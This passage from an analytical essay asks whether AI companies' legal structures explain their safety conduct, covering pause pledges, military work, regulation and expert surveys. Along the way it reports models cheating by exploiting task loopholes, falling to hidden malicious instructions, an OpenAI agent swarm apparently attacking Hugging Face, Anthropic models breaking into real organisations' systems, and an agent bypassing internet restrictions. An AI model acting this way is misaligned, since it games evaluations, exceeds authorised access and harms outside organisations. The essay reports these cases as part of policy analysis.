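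Tests of the models themselves give a third picture. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for security flaws, measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes in a task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for two Anthropic models, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, which compromised them about 2.5 per cent of the time. A company can therefore rank near the bottom on one behaviour and top on another, depending partly on which of its models the testers choose. Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter leads the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, so it would be better if another tester confirmed OpenAI's low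 cheating rate.

Stated aims are no better a guide to behaviour. Six of the eight developers Ada coded earlier also appear in the index. The three she coded as humanitarian (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) average 1.87 on the index, and the two she coded as intellectualist (xAI and DeepSeek) average 0.56, which agrees with the direction of the 2020 figures. But Anthropic, whose aim she had to leave unspecified, has the highest score, and Ben's looser reading gives all six except DeepSeek a humanitarian aim. More directly, the Future of Life Institute found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and lobbying, and it called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for safety practice.

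### Broken pledges and real pauses

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was then a private PBC. It had not yet listed on the stock market or created its founders' special share, and the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board. The listing therefore cannot explain the change, and the structure meant to protect such promises did not prevent it.

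Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause. In April 2025, six months before its reorganisation, OpenAI changed its framework to let it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. The four companies cover nearly the whole range of corporate control at the frontier, from a trust and a nonprofit to a parent company and a single founder, yet all of them weakened or voided their pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable alternative.

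In the summer, two of the four did pause. In July OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

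OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training bypassed a restriction on internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By 19 November OpenAI had released newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

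These pauses count against a claim by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, who told the Future of Life Institute in July that companies were planning to release systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe. Two months later, OpenAI held back at least one model. But the companies paused for weeks to make repairs after accidents, and neither restored a general promise to stop when its safeguards fall behind.

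The two companies' accidents are a simpler explanation than their structures, though both are PBCs with an outside body above the board. OpenAI's managers announced its pauses, and nothing public suggests that the Foundation or Anthropic's trust ordered any of them.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and international cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, whose xAI has neither a trust nor a nonprofit above it, posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed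 Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta, an ordinary listed company controlled by one man, therefore rejected the general policy but had done something similar in a particular case.

Military work shows the same mixture. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all restricted military use of their models, then reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without limits, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Future of Life Institute reports that it lost the contract. This refusal is better evidence of principle than any mission statement because it cost Anthropic money, but it is only one decision, and the institute's reviewers criticised the company for other military engagements.

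### Size, competition, leadership and regulation

Size does not explain the ratings well. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba are all very large, but their scores range from 0.87 to 2.01. Small companies have fewer people to run tests and write policies, which may have lowered Mistral's and DeepSeek's scores. The top three have all spent several years at the frontier, and many of the indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, suit companies that have had time to build such programmes.

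Competition explains the broken pledges better than anything else. One reviewer observed that none of the developers has to apply its rules strictly when competitors do not follow similar practices. By July, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but the Future of Life Institute found that every proposal required rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. This fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team's caution depends on its rivals and its enmity towards them, whatever its legal form.

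Leadership also matters, and its effects are hard to separate from those of form. The reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to risk changed after its leadership did, while its founder kept control. Anthropic's founders chose a PBC and a trust because they already worried about safety, so the structure may reflect their views more than it shapes the company's conduct. Testing this would require a change of leaders under the same structure, which Anthropic has not had. xAI's history is a reason not to read too much into the choice of form. It started as a standard for-profit company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation a month later and gave up that status in May 2024.

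Organisational form helps to explain one kind of gap between a project's words and its conduct. The reviewers contrasted the public messages of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, with the lobbying of Google, which they found largely uncooperative on policy. Hassabis leads a unit of Google and does not set the parent company's political strategy. A similar gap is likely between other subsidiaries' stated aims and their parent companies' conduct.

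Regulation visibly affects what companies publish. Five of the nine companies had published and updated safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. In the transparency ranking, companies that signed the European Union's code of practice tended to score a little higher, according to Exame. In China, binding rules and government standards cover much of what companies promise voluntarily in the United States, so the absence of a published framework at DeepSeek or Z.ai is weaker evidence of neglect than it would be at an American company. But Mistral, which is subject to the European Union's rules, came last. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed a lack of regulation for the poor grades of December 2025, though the grades alone cannot show what stricter rules would have achieved.

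With nine companies and at least four rival explanations, no statistical method can isolate the effect of form. The best-supported view is that form mainly affects who could intervene. The OpenAI Foundation's committee, which is outside the management, can lawfully stop a release. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives. Kolter's testimony about delayed models is almost the only public evidence on how often such powers change a decision.

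### Whom would experts trust to build AGI?

Researchers have rarely asked experts this question directly. Baum and colleagues did so at AGI-09, a 2009 conference of people working on AGI, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises the results. They asked 21 attendees to estimate the probability of a strongly negative outcome for humanity in each of three scenarios, in which the first AGI able to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the American military, or a private company focused on profit. (In a Turing test, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is human.)

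There was no consensus, and Fitzgerald and colleagues note that views diverged most on open-source and military development. This fits the older arguments, because there is an obvious case for and against each form. Open development lets outsiders find faults but also lets anyone copy the system. An army can guard its secrets but is also the owner most likely to use AGI as a weapon.

The 21 respondents were too few to represent the field and were not a random sample. Eleven came from academia, six of them doctoral students, and only two were researchers at major corporations. AI Impacts thinks people who attend such a conference probably expect human-level AI unusually soon. The survey also did not ask about universities, nonprofits or companies with a public purpose. The respondents had never seen a private company spend tens of billions of dollars on a model, so their answers are a poor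 guide to what experts would say in 2026. Their disagreement is still informative, because people who had thought hard about AGI could not agree even on which organisational form was most dangerous.

### Does the law sort by form?

Legislators have mostly passed over form and used computing power, revenue and purpose instead.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a "provider" may be a company, a public authority or any other body, whether or not it charges for its model. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Because this exemption depends on purpose, it can cover a company's research model but not a model that a university releases for general use. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity". Providers that publish their models under a free licence are exempt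 from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, shows how the threshold for systemic risk works. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing used in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the short pieces into which developers split text). Apertus has 70 billion parameters and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so

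6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

operations. This is below the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. If the universities trained a model twice as large on the same amount of text, they would cross it and take on the same duties as a company.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. This revenue test exempts start-ups from the heavier duties, but it can produce odd results for other organisational forms. Stanford University takes in billions of dollars a year, so it would probably count as a large developer if it trained such a model. A private laboratory with rich investors and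 no product, as Safe Superintelligence was in 2025, could train the same model and avoid the heavier duties.

New York's legislature came closest to sorting developers by form. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, but exempted accredited colleges and universities for their academic research. The state later replaced the spending test with a revenue test like California's, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An exemption for universities has little effect while none of them trains models on this scale. If a company moved a training run into a university to avoid the law, the exemption would matter more, and its limit to academic research would be the main safeguard.

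In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only two of the nine companies with a published whistleblowing policy. Laws in Illinois (SB 315) and California forbid frontier developers to retaliate against staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and require an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates on the investigation. Once rules like these apply to every large developer, the difference between companies, which now looks like a product of form or leadership, may largely disappear.
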